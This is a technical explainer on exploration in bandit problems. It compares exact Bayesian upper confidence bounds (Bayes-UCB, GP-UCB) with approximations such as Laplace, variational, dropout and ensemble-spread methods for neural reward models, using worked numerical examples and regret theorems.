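# Ensemble Variance as a Stand-in for Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds in Exploration

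## Exploration and the Bayesian upper confidence bound

An agent that learns from its own choices sees rewards only for the actions it takes, so it knows little about the actions it avoids, however good they might be. Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from its result. A large family of exploration methods gives every action an upper confidence bound (UCB), an optimistic estimate of its value, and takes the action with the highest bound. The Bayesian version computes this estimate from a posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions that results from updating a prior belief on the data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network, so engineers often train several networks and treat the disagreement among their predictions as the uncertainty. Whether that works depends on what the exact bound measures and guarantees.

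### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. An agent has K actions, called arms. In each round t it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's unknown distribution, but doesn't see what rewards the other arms would have given. Let μₐ be the mean reward of arm a and μ⋆ the highest of these means. The regret after T rounds is the expected sum of the gaps μ⋆ − μₐ over the arms the agent picked, which is the reward it lost by not picking the best arm every time. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees a context before each choice, such as a user's prompt, and the mean reward depends on both the context and the action. A reward model learns to predict this mean. In language-model work, the actions are usually candidate responses to a prompt.

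The obvious policy, called greedy, takes whichever arm has the best average so far, and it can settle permanently on a worse arm. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the classic example. Each arm returns 1 or 0, and the agent tries each arm once. The best arm returns 0 and another arm returns 1. The other arm's average can never fall back to 0, so the agent never tries the best arm again. With two arms that return 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, this unlucky start has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and after it the agent loses 0.1 per round on average. The expected regret over a million rounds is therefore at least 8,000.

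A small bonus for neglected arms fixes this. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule called UCB1. For rewards between 0 and 1, an arm with average x̄ after n pulls scores x̄ + √(2 ln t / n) at round t. The bonus shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly when it pulls others. Auer and colleagues proved that regret under UCB1 grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. For the 0.9 and 0.8 arms, their theorem limits regret to about 1,106 after a million rounds. Wolf (2025), in *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, ran UCB1 on these two arms 100 times and measured an average regret of 238.

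The greedy policy often fails, but not always. Slivkins and colleagues consider an agent that knows the true reward function belongs to some finite class. They define a decoy as another function in the class whose best arm is suboptimal but whose prediction of that arm's reward is correct. Once the agent has fitted the decoy, it keeps taking that arm because the rewards keep matching the prediction. If a decoy exists, the greedy policy has some chance, possibly very small, of staying with it forever, and expected regret grows linearly. If none exists, regret grows only logarithmically. Linear reward functions over a fixed set of arms have decoys in almost all cases. With contexts, the greedy policy succeeds for linear models if the contexts are diverse enough. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) also reports sublinear, though not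 optimal, regret when the number of arms is large. So a greedy baseline's success in an experiment is weak evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimate it competed with, because the problem may not have needed one.

### Taking an action and asking about it

An agent can query an action by taking it and receiving its reward, as when a shop recommends a product and sees whether the customer buys it. A poor recommendation loses the shop a sale, and that loss adds to its regret. The agent can also query an action by asking a teacher to evaluate it without taking it. For example, an annotator can rate a chatbot's candidate response before any user sees it, so a bad response wastes only the annotator's time.

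Regret is the natural measure when the agent's mistakes count against it. If only the number of questions is limited, the goal is to make the best possible final choice after a given number of them. The lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* treat this search for the best arm as a separate problem, which takes on the order of Σ 1/Δ² rounds, where Δ is each arm's gap to the best. A third goal is to learn the whole reward function well. For that, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, describe a rule that ignores predicted reward and always samples where the posterior standard deviation is largest. They call it wasteful for finding a maximum, because it reduces uncertainty even where no maximum could be. An upper confidence bound concentrates sampling on actions that might be the best. This uses a teacher's time well if the reward model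 will later serve to pick good actions, but less well if the model must also be accurate about bad ones.

### Uncertainty about the mean, and noise

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior p(f), a probability distribution over the reward functions f it considers possible. The likelihood p(D | f) is the probability of the data D if f were the true function. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior:

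p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) p(f)

Take a single arm with mean reward μ. Let the prior for μ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and let every reward equal μ plus independent normal noise of variance σ². After n pulls with average x̄, the posterior for μ is again normal, with

mean = n x̄ / (n + σ²) and variance = σ² / (n + σ²).

The posterior variance measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, so it falls toward zero as the number of pulls n grows. The noise variance σ² stays the same. The variance of a prediction of the next reward is the sum of the two. With σ² = 1 and 999 pulls, that sum is 0.001 + 1. The estimate of the arm's mean is then almost exact, although the next reward is still hard to predict. Another pull would barely improve the estimate, so only the 0.001 is a reason to explore.

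The word "variance" causes some confusion here, because several well-known UCB rules contain a variance that isn't the posterior's. UCB1-Normal, which Auer and colleagues designed for normal rewards of unknown variance, is one. Nilsson, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits*, write its score as

x̄ + √(16 s² ln(t − 1) / n),

where s² is the sample variance of the rewards the arm has paid so far. UCB-V, the subject of Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, has a similar term in s²/n plus a correction that shrinks like 1/n. In both rules s² estimates the noise. It settles near σ² and remains there. The bonus shrinks only because the formula divides by n, and it is the ratio s/√n, the standard error of the average, that resembles a posterior standard deviation. Suppose a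 slot machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 pulls s is still about 10, while s/√n is 0.1. An agent that added a multiple of s itself to the average would keep coming back to this machine for no reason.

Knowing the noise level helps the agent judge how many pulls it needs to estimate a mean accurately. Audibert and colleagues proved that using variance estimates gives a major advantage over rules without them when the inferior arms have low-variance payoffs. On the 0.9 and 0.8 arms, Wolf measured a regret of 238 for UCB1, 110 for UCB-V, and 31 for UCB-Tuned, a variance-based relative of UCB1 that lacks a proven regret bound. These gains come from a better estimate of noise, so they are not evidence about ensemble variance, which is used in exploration to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

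### The Bayes-UCB index

Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, built an index directly from the posterior. Let πₐ be the posterior for arm a's mean reward after the first t − 1 rounds. Let Q(p; πₐ) be its quantile of order p, the value that a draw from πₐ stays below with probability p. The Bayes-UCB index at round t is

qₐ(t) = Q(1 − 1/(t (log t)ᶜ); πₐ),

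and the agent takes the arm with the highest index. The constant c controls a logarithmic correction that the proofs need. Setting c = 0 leaves the plain 1 − 1/t quantile, which the software library SMPyBandits, in its *Policies.BayesUCB module*, implements. At round 100 the agent then scores each arm by a value that, under the posterior, the arm's true mean has one chance in 100 of exceeding.

The 1/t rate is sensible because it keeps underestimates rare. If the prior is right, the chance that a given arm's true mean lies above its index at round t is exactly 1/t. These chances sum to roughly ln T over T rounds, so in a million rounds the index is expected to fall below the arm's true mean about 14 times. With a fixed 95% quantile, the expected number is 50,000.

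Logarithmic growth is also the best possible. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any strategy with low regret on every problem in a family must take an inferior arm a at least about log T / KL(a, best) times in T rounds. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly samples from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. For the 0.8 and 0.9 arms it is 0.044, so the lower bound is about 311 pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds, or a regret of 31, roughly what UCB-Tuned achieved in Wolf's runs.

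For rewards of 0 or 1, Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Bayes-UCB reaches this floor asymptotically. Kaufmann (2012) states the theorem in *On Bayesian bandit algorithms* for a uniform prior on each arm's mean and c ≥ 5. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Kaufmann (2016) extended the result to one-parameter exponential families, which include Bernoulli and Poisson rewards and normal rewards of known variance. The extended theorem allows any prior density that is positive over the whole range of possible means, but it requires c ≥ 7 and a slightly modified index, which clips each arm's average to a known interval that contains all the true means.

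Both theorems bound frequentist regret, meaning that they hold for every fixed setting of the arms and not just on average over the prior. A poor prior can therefore increase regret early on without changing its long-run growth rate, as long as the prior rules out no possible setting. The prior has this limited effect because, as Kaufmann shows, the posterior quantile always lies between two non-Bayesian indices from confidence intervals based on the KL divergence. But the theorems assume that the arms are independent and that the agent computes the quantiles exactly. A neural reward model breaks both assumptions, since its actions share parameters and its posterior can't be computed exactly.

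Bayes-UCB is itself an approximation, because a fully Bayes-optimal agent would plan over every posterior it might come to hold, and there are usually too many to handle. An early version of Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier's *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms from a frequentist point of view* introduces the quantile rule as "a crude approximation of the optimal Bayesian decision rule". It compares the rule over 500 rounds with the finite-horizon Gittins index, which does look ahead to the end of the game. The Gittins index had lower regret on two problems, one with arms with means 0.1 and 0.2 and the other with means 0.45 and 0.55. An ensemble that imitates Bayes-UCB is therefore approximating a good heuristic, and some departures from it might be improvements.

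### The Gaussian case, with two arms

If the posterior for an arm's mean is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, its quantile of order p is m + Φ⁻¹(p) s, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With c = 0 the Bayes-UCB index becomes

m + β s, with β = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/t).

The bonus multiplier β is the same for all arms in a given round and grows slowly, from 2.33 at round 100 to 3.09 at round 1,000 and 4.75 at round 1,000,000. Ensembles imitate this form, with the members' average prediction in place of m and their spread in place of s.

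In a two-armed example with the N(0, 1) prior and noise variance 1, the agent has pulled arm A nine times and arm B once. The next round is round 11, so β = 1.335.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls | 9 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Posterior mean | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.316 | 0.707 |
| Index at round 11 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

The agent chooses B, although A has the higher mean. It doesn't stay with B for long unless B yields high rewards. If the next two pulls of B both return 0.20, B's posterior mean stays at 0.20 and its standard deviation falls to 0.5. At round 13 the indices are 0.99 for A and 0.91 for B, and the agent goes back to A.

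Any β above about 0.87 leads to the choice of B at round 11, but the size of the bonus depends on the exact value. Restoring the logarithmic correction with c = 5, as in the 2012 theorem, raises β at that round from 1.335 to about 3.05. Theory therefore leaves a good deal of freedom in setting β, even when the posterior is exact.

When the posterior isn't normal, "mean plus β standard deviations" only approximates the quantile, sometimes badly. With a uniform prior, an arm with 0-or-1 rewards that has returned 0 on all nine pulls has a Beta(1, 10) posterior, with mean 0.091 and standard deviation 0.083. At round 1,000 the exact quantile is 0.50, but the Gaussian formula gives 0.35, so an algorithm using the formula explores this arm too little. For an arm that has returned 1 on all nine pulls, the formula gives 1.17, although the mean reward can't exceed 1.

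Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, instead draws one reward function at random from the same posterior and takes the action that is best under it. It therefore takes each action with the probability that the action is the best one. At round 11 of the two-arm example, it would choose B about 33% of the time, while Bayes-UCB would choose B with certainty. Kaufmann found that the two rules performed about equally in her experiments, with each slightly ahead in some of them. She points out that any agent that can draw from the posterior can also run Bayes-UCB, by estimating the quantile from several draws.

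### Functions instead of separate arms

Separate arms are a poor model when actions resemble one another. If two responses differ by a word, a reward for one should shift the estimate for the other. Gaussian processes are the standard way to do this exactly. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) fixes the covariance between the values at x and x′, and so how smooth the functions are. Given noisy rewards y at some set of points, the posterior at any point x is normal with

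mean m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

K contains the kernel values between pairs of sampled points, k(x) contains those between x and each sampled point, and I is the identity matrix. The noise variance σ² is treated as a known constant and is separate from the posterior variance s²(x). The rewards y appear only in the formula for the mean, so for a fixed kernel the posterior variance depends on which points the agent has sampled, not on the rewards it observed.

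Srinivas and colleagues proposed GP-UCB, which takes the point with the highest m(x) + β s(x) (they write the multiplier as √βₜ). They describe this score as an upper quantile of the posterior at x, so the rule is Bayes-UCB for functions. Without the bonus, they note, the rule "tends to get stuck in shallow local optima", as greedy selection does. Their main theorem covers a finite set of |D| actions and a reward function drawn from the agent's prior. If the squared multiplier is 2 log(|D| t² π² / 6δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is of the order of √(T γ log |D|), up to logarithmic factors, for all T. Here γ is the most information that any T observations could yield about the function. It is small when the kernel is smooth, because each observation then reveals a lot about nearby points. For a common smooth kernel in d dimensions, the regret grows like √(T (log T)^(d+1)),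 so the average loss per round goes to zero.

With two actions and δ = 0.1, the theorem's multiplier is 4.07 at round 11, three times the value in the two-arm example. The guarantee is weaker if the function is not drawn from the prior. For a fixed function of bounded complexity under the kernel, *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) gives the original GP-UCB bound as γ√T rather than √(γT).

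### Rewards from comparisons

Teachers often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on either. Learning a reward model from such judgements requires a likelihood that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

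where r is the reward function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 0.34, the gap between the posterior means of arms A and B, gives 0.58, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Only the difference matters. If every reward went up by 10, all the preference probabilities would stay the same, so no number of comparisons can settle the overall level of r. The uncertainty that comparisons can remove is uncertainty about differences, and its variance is

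Var(r(a) − r(b)) = Var(r(a)) + Var(r(b)) − 2 Cov(r(a), r(b)).

When the rewards of two responses have high covariance, each reward may be very uncertain while the difference between them is nearly certain. An agent that considers only the standard deviation of each reward would miss this.

Epistemic uncertainty is also distinct from noise when the teacher compares responses. If an agent knows both rewards exactly and they are equal, the teacher's answers will still split evenly. A predicted probability near one half can therefore mean that the agent knows the responses are equally good or that it has no idea which is better, and asking the teacher is worthwhile only in the second case. The posterior distinguishes these cases, but the Bradley-Terry likelihood makes it harder to compute. A normal prior combined with normal noise gave a normal posterior in the two-arm example, but combining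 that prior with the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives a posterior with no closed form, even for a single pair of responses.

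## Why the exact bound is out of reach for complex reward models

For a neural reward model, the Bayes-UCB index depends on an integral over all the network's parameters. Write θ for the parameters and f_θ(x) for the reward they predict for action x. With the plain quantile, the index at round t is the value v at which the posterior probability

P(f_θ(x) ≤ v | D) = ∫ 1[f_θ(x) ≤ v] p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

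reaches 1 − 1/t. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 for parameter settings that predict at most v and 0 for all others. The top integral therefore adds up the weight of those settings, and the bottom one adds up the weight of all settings. Doing this on a grid works only in a few dimensions. With ten grid values per parameter, a model with three parameters needs 1,000 evaluations. One with 100 parameters, which is tiny for a network, needs 10¹⁰⁰.

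### Where the closed form ends

The two-arm example needed no grid because its normal prior and normal noise are conjugate, which means the posterior has the same form as the prior. A Beta prior with 0-or-1 rewards is also conjugate, as is a linear reward model with normal weights and normal noise. Conjugate posteriors also stay the same size as data come in. For the linear model, a mean and a covariance summarise everything the agent has seen, and a new reward only changes their values.

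Neural networks lose this property even when the noise is normal, because their predictions aren't linear in their weights. The posterior over the weights usually has many separate peaks. In a layer of 20 hidden units, for example, reordering the units changes the weights but not the function, so each peak has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ copies. The copies aren't a problem in themselves, since they all represent the same reward function, but no single normal distribution over the weights resembles the whole posterior.

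Preference data make the exact posterior hard to compute even for a linear reward model. Each answered comparison multiplies the posterior by another logistic factor, and the product can't be summarized by a fixed set of numbers, so the agent has to keep every comparison. The calculation is still easy for a single pair of responses. If the reward difference has an N(0, 1) prior and the teacher prefers response a once, numerical integration gives a posterior mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91. For a reward model with 1,000 features, the same calculation requires integrating over 1,000 dimensions.

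Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid the integral by drawing parameter settings from a random process whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Yellapragada and Konkimalla (2019), in *Variational Bayes*, say these methods have asymptotic guarantees but are slow because they sample repeatedly. The Bayes-UCB index is especially hard to estimate this way because at round 10,000 it is the 0.9999 quantile. Only about one draw in 10,000 exceeds that quantile, so a decent estimate takes tens of thousands of draws. Each draw is a complete network, and every new observation changes the posterior.

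### What an exact update costs

A Gaussian process has an exact posterior over functions, but its formulas require the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per observation. Inverting the matrix takes time that grows with the cube of the number of observations, from around 10⁹ operations for 1,000 observations to around 10¹⁵ for 100,000. The matrix for 100,000 observations has 10¹⁰ entries and fills 40 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. An agent can instead update the previous round's solution in time that grows with the square of the number of observations, but each round still takes longer than the one before.

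Researchers sometimes discard data to save computation. For example, *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) compared its neural network method with a kernel-based UCB rule closely related to GP-UCB, but stopped giving the kernel method new data after 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds. This partly explains why the kernel method did worse. A Gaussian process posterior also has no closed form when the feedback consists of comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

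With a normal distribution over a network's parameters, memory and computation grow with the number of parameters instead of the number of observations. A full covariance matrix for one million parameters has 10¹² entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, give 7.45 terabytes, which corresponds to 8 bytes per entry, and about 10¹⁸ operations to invert the matrix. For ten million parameters, they give 745 terabytes and 10²¹ operations. Their machine had eight graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters would need nearly 200 million terabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

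The operation counts are somewhat too high. When one observation changes the matrix in only one direction, a standard formula can update the existing inverse in about 10¹² operations for a million parameters. That formula doesn't reduce the memory required, and the result would still be only a normal approximation to a posterior that isn't normal.

### A reward model small enough for exact updates

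Exact updates are practical if the reward function can take only a limited number of forms. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study such a case, the hidden utility bandit, in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. Each arm returns a random item, whose utility the agent receives but does not observe. In any round the agent can pull an arm or pay a teacher to compare two items. Teachers answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the utility difference multiplied by a rationality parameter that is higher for more reliable teachers.

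In the main test, a system recommends conferences to a student who values application, benchmark and theory papers at 8, 5 and 1. One conference offers 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another offers 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The agent therefore needs a posterior over the sizes of the three utilities, because knowing their order is not enough.

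An agent can compute the exact bound by treating the utilities as discrete. If each of three items has ten possible utilities, there are 1,000 candidate utility functions. After each answer, the agent multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This replaces the integral over parameters with a sum of 1,000 terms. With 20 items, the sum would have 10²⁰ terms.

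Freedman and colleagues assume a parameter space small enough for precise belief updates, so that they can study the choice of teacher without errors from approximating the reward function. In 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each of 20 recommendation problems, their planner earned more discounted reward than baselines that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop. Even with this small parameter space, the planner represents its beliefs by weighted samples when it looks ahead. They expect that a neural reward model would require approximate inference instead of precise updates, and they name Laplace approximations and ensembles as candidates.

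### Cheaper posteriors and what they leave out

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred at its peak. Training finds the peak, and the curvature of the log posterior there determines the covariance. To keep the matrix small, engineers often treat only the last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers turn each action x into a fixed feature vector φ(x), and the reward is φ(x)ᵀw with uncertain weights w. For preference data the curvature matrix is

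H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) (φ(a) − φ(b))(φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the answered comparisons, p is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers a to b, and λ measures how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero. The standard deviation of an action's reward is then √(φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x)), and multiplying it by β gives the bonus. With 4,096 features, H takes only 67 megabytes.

In the example with one answered comparison, assuming a normal posterior causes little error. The Laplace approximation gives a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.90, close to the exact 0.41 and 0.91. At round 100, its quantile is 2.49 and the exact quantile is 2.56. Fixing the features is a more serious problem. If the earlier layers give a good response and a bad one nearly the same features, data on either one leave the last layer with little uncertainty about both. Zhou and colleagues note that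 last-layer methods have had great empirical success but lack regret guarantees.

Variational inference searches a convenient family of distributions q(θ) for the member closest to the posterior, usually by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q, posterior). This divergence equals log p(D) minus a quantity that depends only on q, the prior and the likelihood. Since log p(D) is the same for every q, maximising that quantity minimises the divergence without computing the intractable integral p(D). The agent then draws parameters from q and computes the bound from the resulting predictions.

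The usual family consists of normal distributions with independent parameters, which takes two numbers per parameter instead of a full covariance matrix. Assuming independence can badly distort the bonus. Suppose two parameters each have posterior variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so an action whose reward is the first parameter alone gets less than half the proper bonus. An action whose reward is the sum of the two gets a variance of 0.38 instead of 3.8, and one whose reward is their difference gets 0.38 instead of 0.2. These errors change the ranking of actions, and no choice of β corrects all of them. A single normal distribution also covers at most one of the posterior's peaks.

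Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The Monte Carlo version also leaves dropout on after training, runs the network several times on the same action and uses the variation in the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Zhu and Van Roy list it with ensembles among the methods that practitioners most often use in contextual bandits. It can be interpreted as a form of variational inference, but with a fixed dropout rate its variation need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, in a model whose only parameter is a weight w, dropout might remove the weight 10% of the time and scale it up otherwise, so that the average output is w. The standard deviation of the output is then w/3, however many rewards the agent has seen.

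Zhou and colleagues' own method, NeuralUCB, builds its bound from gradients. The gradient g(x) records how much a small change in each parameter would alter the predicted reward of x. After scaling by the network's width, the score is

f(x) + β √(g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x)), with Z = λI + Σ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the actions the agent has taken. The bonus is large when a prediction depends on combinations of parameters that past rewards have barely tested. This is the bound for a linear model with the gradients as its features, so it ignores any uncertainty that a linear approximation to the network misses.

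NeuralUCB guarantees that regret over T rounds grows at most roughly like d̃√T for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, where d̃ is an effective dimension that can be much smaller than the number of parameters. But one step of the proof requires a network width of at least order T⁷, or 10²⁸ for 10,000 rounds. The proof also assumes that a kernel matrix over all the available actions is invertible, which fails if the same action appears twice. Zhou and colleagues say the width requirement is probably not tight, and they ran their experiments with widths of 20 and 100. They used the full matrix Z only for the smaller network, which had 420 parameters, and kept only its diagonal for the larger ones.

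Zhu and Van Roy couldn't run the full version on their recommendation problems, so they computed gradients for the last layer only. With a simple network on news data, choosing an action took 0.0098 seconds with this reduced method and 0.0006 seconds with an ensemble. On a second problem with 3,327 items to score each round, the times were 1.60 and 0.018 seconds. Ensembles took longer to train, at 0.72 seconds compared with 0.13 on the news data, but they needed no matrix over the parameters.

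### Small errors and linear regret

All these methods produce a distribution Q that differs from the exact posterior Π. One might hope that a sufficiently small difference does no lasting damage. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, showed that a small difference isn't enough to guarantee this. They measure the error by the α-divergence

D_α(Π, Q) = (1 − ∫ π(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx) / (α(1 − α)),

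where π and q are the two densities. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL(Π, Q), which penalises Q for missing places where Π has weight. As α approaches 0 it becomes KL(Q, Π), which penalises Q for putting weight where Π has little.

Their first theorem concerns Thompson sampling with two arms, where arm 1 is better. It assumes α > 0 and a prior that gives arm 2 some chance of being better. For any error limit ε > 0, there is a fixed rule for turning each posterior into an approximation that satisfies D_α(Π, Q) < ε in every round but makes the agent pick arm 2 with at least some constant probability. Using these approximations in a tenth of the rounds makes regret linear, whatever the agent does in the rest.

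The construction moves a little probability from the region where arm 1 is better to the region where arm 2 is better. For α = 1, an error of 0.01 is enough to make the agent pick the worse arm in about 1% of rounds forever. If the arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the regret over a million rounds is about 1,000, compared with the logarithmic lower bound of about 31.

In the second theorem, the approximation explores too little. The theorem covers α < 1 and two arms, again with arm 1 truly better, and assumes a prior under which arm 2's mean is independent of the difference between the two means. Let z be the prior probability that arm 2 is better. Under some approximation, the agent always picks arm 2, and the approximation's error stays below ε as long as the agent has pulled only arm 2. For every ε > 0 there is a z for which this holds, and for every z > 0 there is such an ε. The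 agent never discovers its mistake, because pulling arm 2 gives no information about which arm is better.

This second result is less alarming than it first appears. For α = 0 the approximation error is log(1/z), so an error of 0.01 requires a prior that is 99% sure of the wrong arm. With an even prior the error is 0.69. The independence condition also excludes the common case where the arms have independent priors, since a low reward from arm 2 would then make arm 1 more likely to be better. A reward model with shared parameters could still satisfy the condition.

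Phan and colleagues also proved that occasional random choices can fix underexploration. In each round the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability pₜ, and otherwise samples from the approximation. The probabilities pₜ must fall to zero while their sum grows without limit, as with pₜ = 1/t. The theorem requires D_α(Π̄, Q̄) < ε for some α ≤ 0, where Π̄ is the posterior probability of each arm being the best and Q̄ is the probability of the approximation choosing it. The rewards must either come from a one-parameter exponential family with bounded parameters, certain smoothness conditions and a prior density bounded away from zero and infinity, or be normal with a common known variance and independent normal priors. Average regret per round then goes to zero for any number of arms and any finite ε, however large.

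In simulations with 50 arms over 3,000 rounds, random choices lowered the regret of a variational approximation and of ensemble sampling with five members. In a separate two-armed test, they didn't help an approximation whose standard deviations were 4.5 times too large, because it already caused too much exploration.

These theorems all concern worst cases. Phan and colleagues state that low regret remains possible, but that a small divergence alone doesn't ensure it. Real approximation errors need not favour the wrong arm in every round.

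### Changing the quantile

*Optimal Regret Is Achievable With Constant Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to Bayes-UCB, which is even more sensitive to misplaced probability. Suppose Q is exact for the better of two arms but puts an extra 1% of the worse arm's probability near the top of the reward range. Thompson sampling would draw one of these values about once in 100 rounds. Bayes-UCB uses the 1 − 1/t quantile, which reaches these values at about round 100 and stays there, so it picks the worse arm every round from then on. For any single α < 1 and any ε, Huang and colleagues constructed an example of this kind with linear regret.

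Their positive result controls the error from both sides. They write the divergence with Q first, and D_α(Q, Π) equals D_(1−α)(Π, Q) in Phan and colleagues' order. The theorem applies to arms with 0-or-1 rewards and independent uniform priors, and has two conditions on the approximation:

- For some α₁ > 1 and some α₂ < 0, both D_α₁(Q, Π) ≤ ε and D_α₂(Q, Π) ≤ ε hold for every arm in every round.
- The approximate posterior of every arm has a density whose support is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

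The α₁ condition prevents Q from putting too much weight where the posterior has little, and the α₂ condition prevents it from leaving too little weight where the posterior has some. Define A₁ = α₁/(α₁ − 1), which is greater than 1, and A₂ = α₂/(α₂ − 1), which lies between 0 and 1. The Enhanced Bayesian UCB rule then scores each arm by the quantile of Q of order

1 − 1/(t^(1/A₂) (log T)ᶜ), with c ≥ 5/A₂.

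Under these conditions, the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm grows no faster than log T, with a leading constant A₁/A₂ times the best possible one. The size of ε affects only lower-order terms. For example, if α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −1, then A₁ = 2 and A₂ = 1/2, so the rule uses 1/t² in place of 1/t and the leading constant is four times the optimum. Ignoring the logarithmic correction, this change raises β at round 100 from 2.33 to 3.72 for a normal Q. With the original 1/t rate, the theorem would guarantee only regret of order √T.

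Huang and colleagues also simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, and distorted the exact posteriors by mixing in wider or narrower ones. Their rule had lower regret than Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling overall, but the simulations omitted the (log T)ᶜ term and the results were averaged over just ten runs. Using the rule also requires knowing a valid α₂, because α₂ determines the quantile.

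### Could an ensemble meet these conditions?

An ensemble's raw predictions can't satisfy the two limits on divergence from the exact posterior. M members give M numbers for an arm's mean reward, and a distribution concentrated on M points has no density, so both divergences are infinite. An engineer could get around this by fitting a smooth distribution to the predictions, such as a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance, but would then have to show that the fitted distribution satisfies both limits for every arm in every round.

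Normal distributions fall outside the theorem, but they make this requirement easier to picture. Let the exact posterior have standard deviation s and the fitted distribution have standard deviation ks. The α₁-divergence is finite only if k² < A₁, and the α₂-divergence only if k² > A₂. With α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −1, the ensemble's spread must stay between 0.71 and 1.41 times the posterior standard deviation. The error in the mean must also stay within a fixed number of posterior standard deviations, which becomes stricter as the posterior narrows. Moving α₁ closer to 1 and α₂ closer to 0 allows a wider range for the spread but raises the leading constant of the regret bound.

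A finite ensemble of random members can't satisfy even this with certainty, since all the members may happen to agree closely about some arm. A proof could at best show that the conditions hold with high probability, and it would need a model whose exact posterior is available for comparison. Nobody can compute Π for a neural reward model, so nobody can check either divergence. Like the theorems for exact Bayes-UCB, this one assumes independent arms.

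The condition for random exploration is easier to meet because it concerns only how often the agent chooses each arm. Q̄ is the share of members that rank an arm first, and KL(Q̄, Π̄) stays finite even if no member ranks a particular arm first. Phan and colleagues use an earlier analysis by Lu and Van Roy to show that, in a bandit with separate arms, an ensemble whose size grows like log T meets the condition with high probability. Adding random choices then makes regret sublinear. This guarantee covers ensemble sampling, which acts on one randomly picked member, but not a rule that adds a multiple of the spread to the mean.

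## Replacing the posterior with an ensemble

An ensemble replaces the posterior with M reward models, its members. If the members' predictions for an action are far apart, the agent treats that action's reward as uncertain and gives it a larger bonus. One round works like this:

1. Train M members on the data so far, with some deliberate difference between them.
2. For each available action x, compute the predictions f₁(x), …, f_M(x).
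3. Compute their mean m(x) and their standard deviation s(x), the spread.
4. Take the action with the largest m(x) + β s(x).
5. Add the observed reward to the data and go back to step 1.

Suppose five members predict 0.15, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 for arm A of the two-arm example, and −0.70, −0.20, 0.20, 0.50 and 1.20 for arm B. The means are 0.54 and 0.20, and the spreads are 0.28 and 0.72. With β = 1.335 the scores are 0.92 and 1.16, so the agent takes B, as it did with the exact posterior. The spreads here are standard deviations computed with M − 1 in the denominator. Using M instead would shrink both by the same factor, and a slightly larger β would compensate.

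Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, applied this rule to Atari games, using ensemble members that predict total future reward instead of the next reward. They set β to 0.1 for every game. If the spread were the standard deviation of a normal posterior, this would give the 54% quantile, which is hardly optimistic. They tuned β instead of deriving it from the Bayes-UCB formula.

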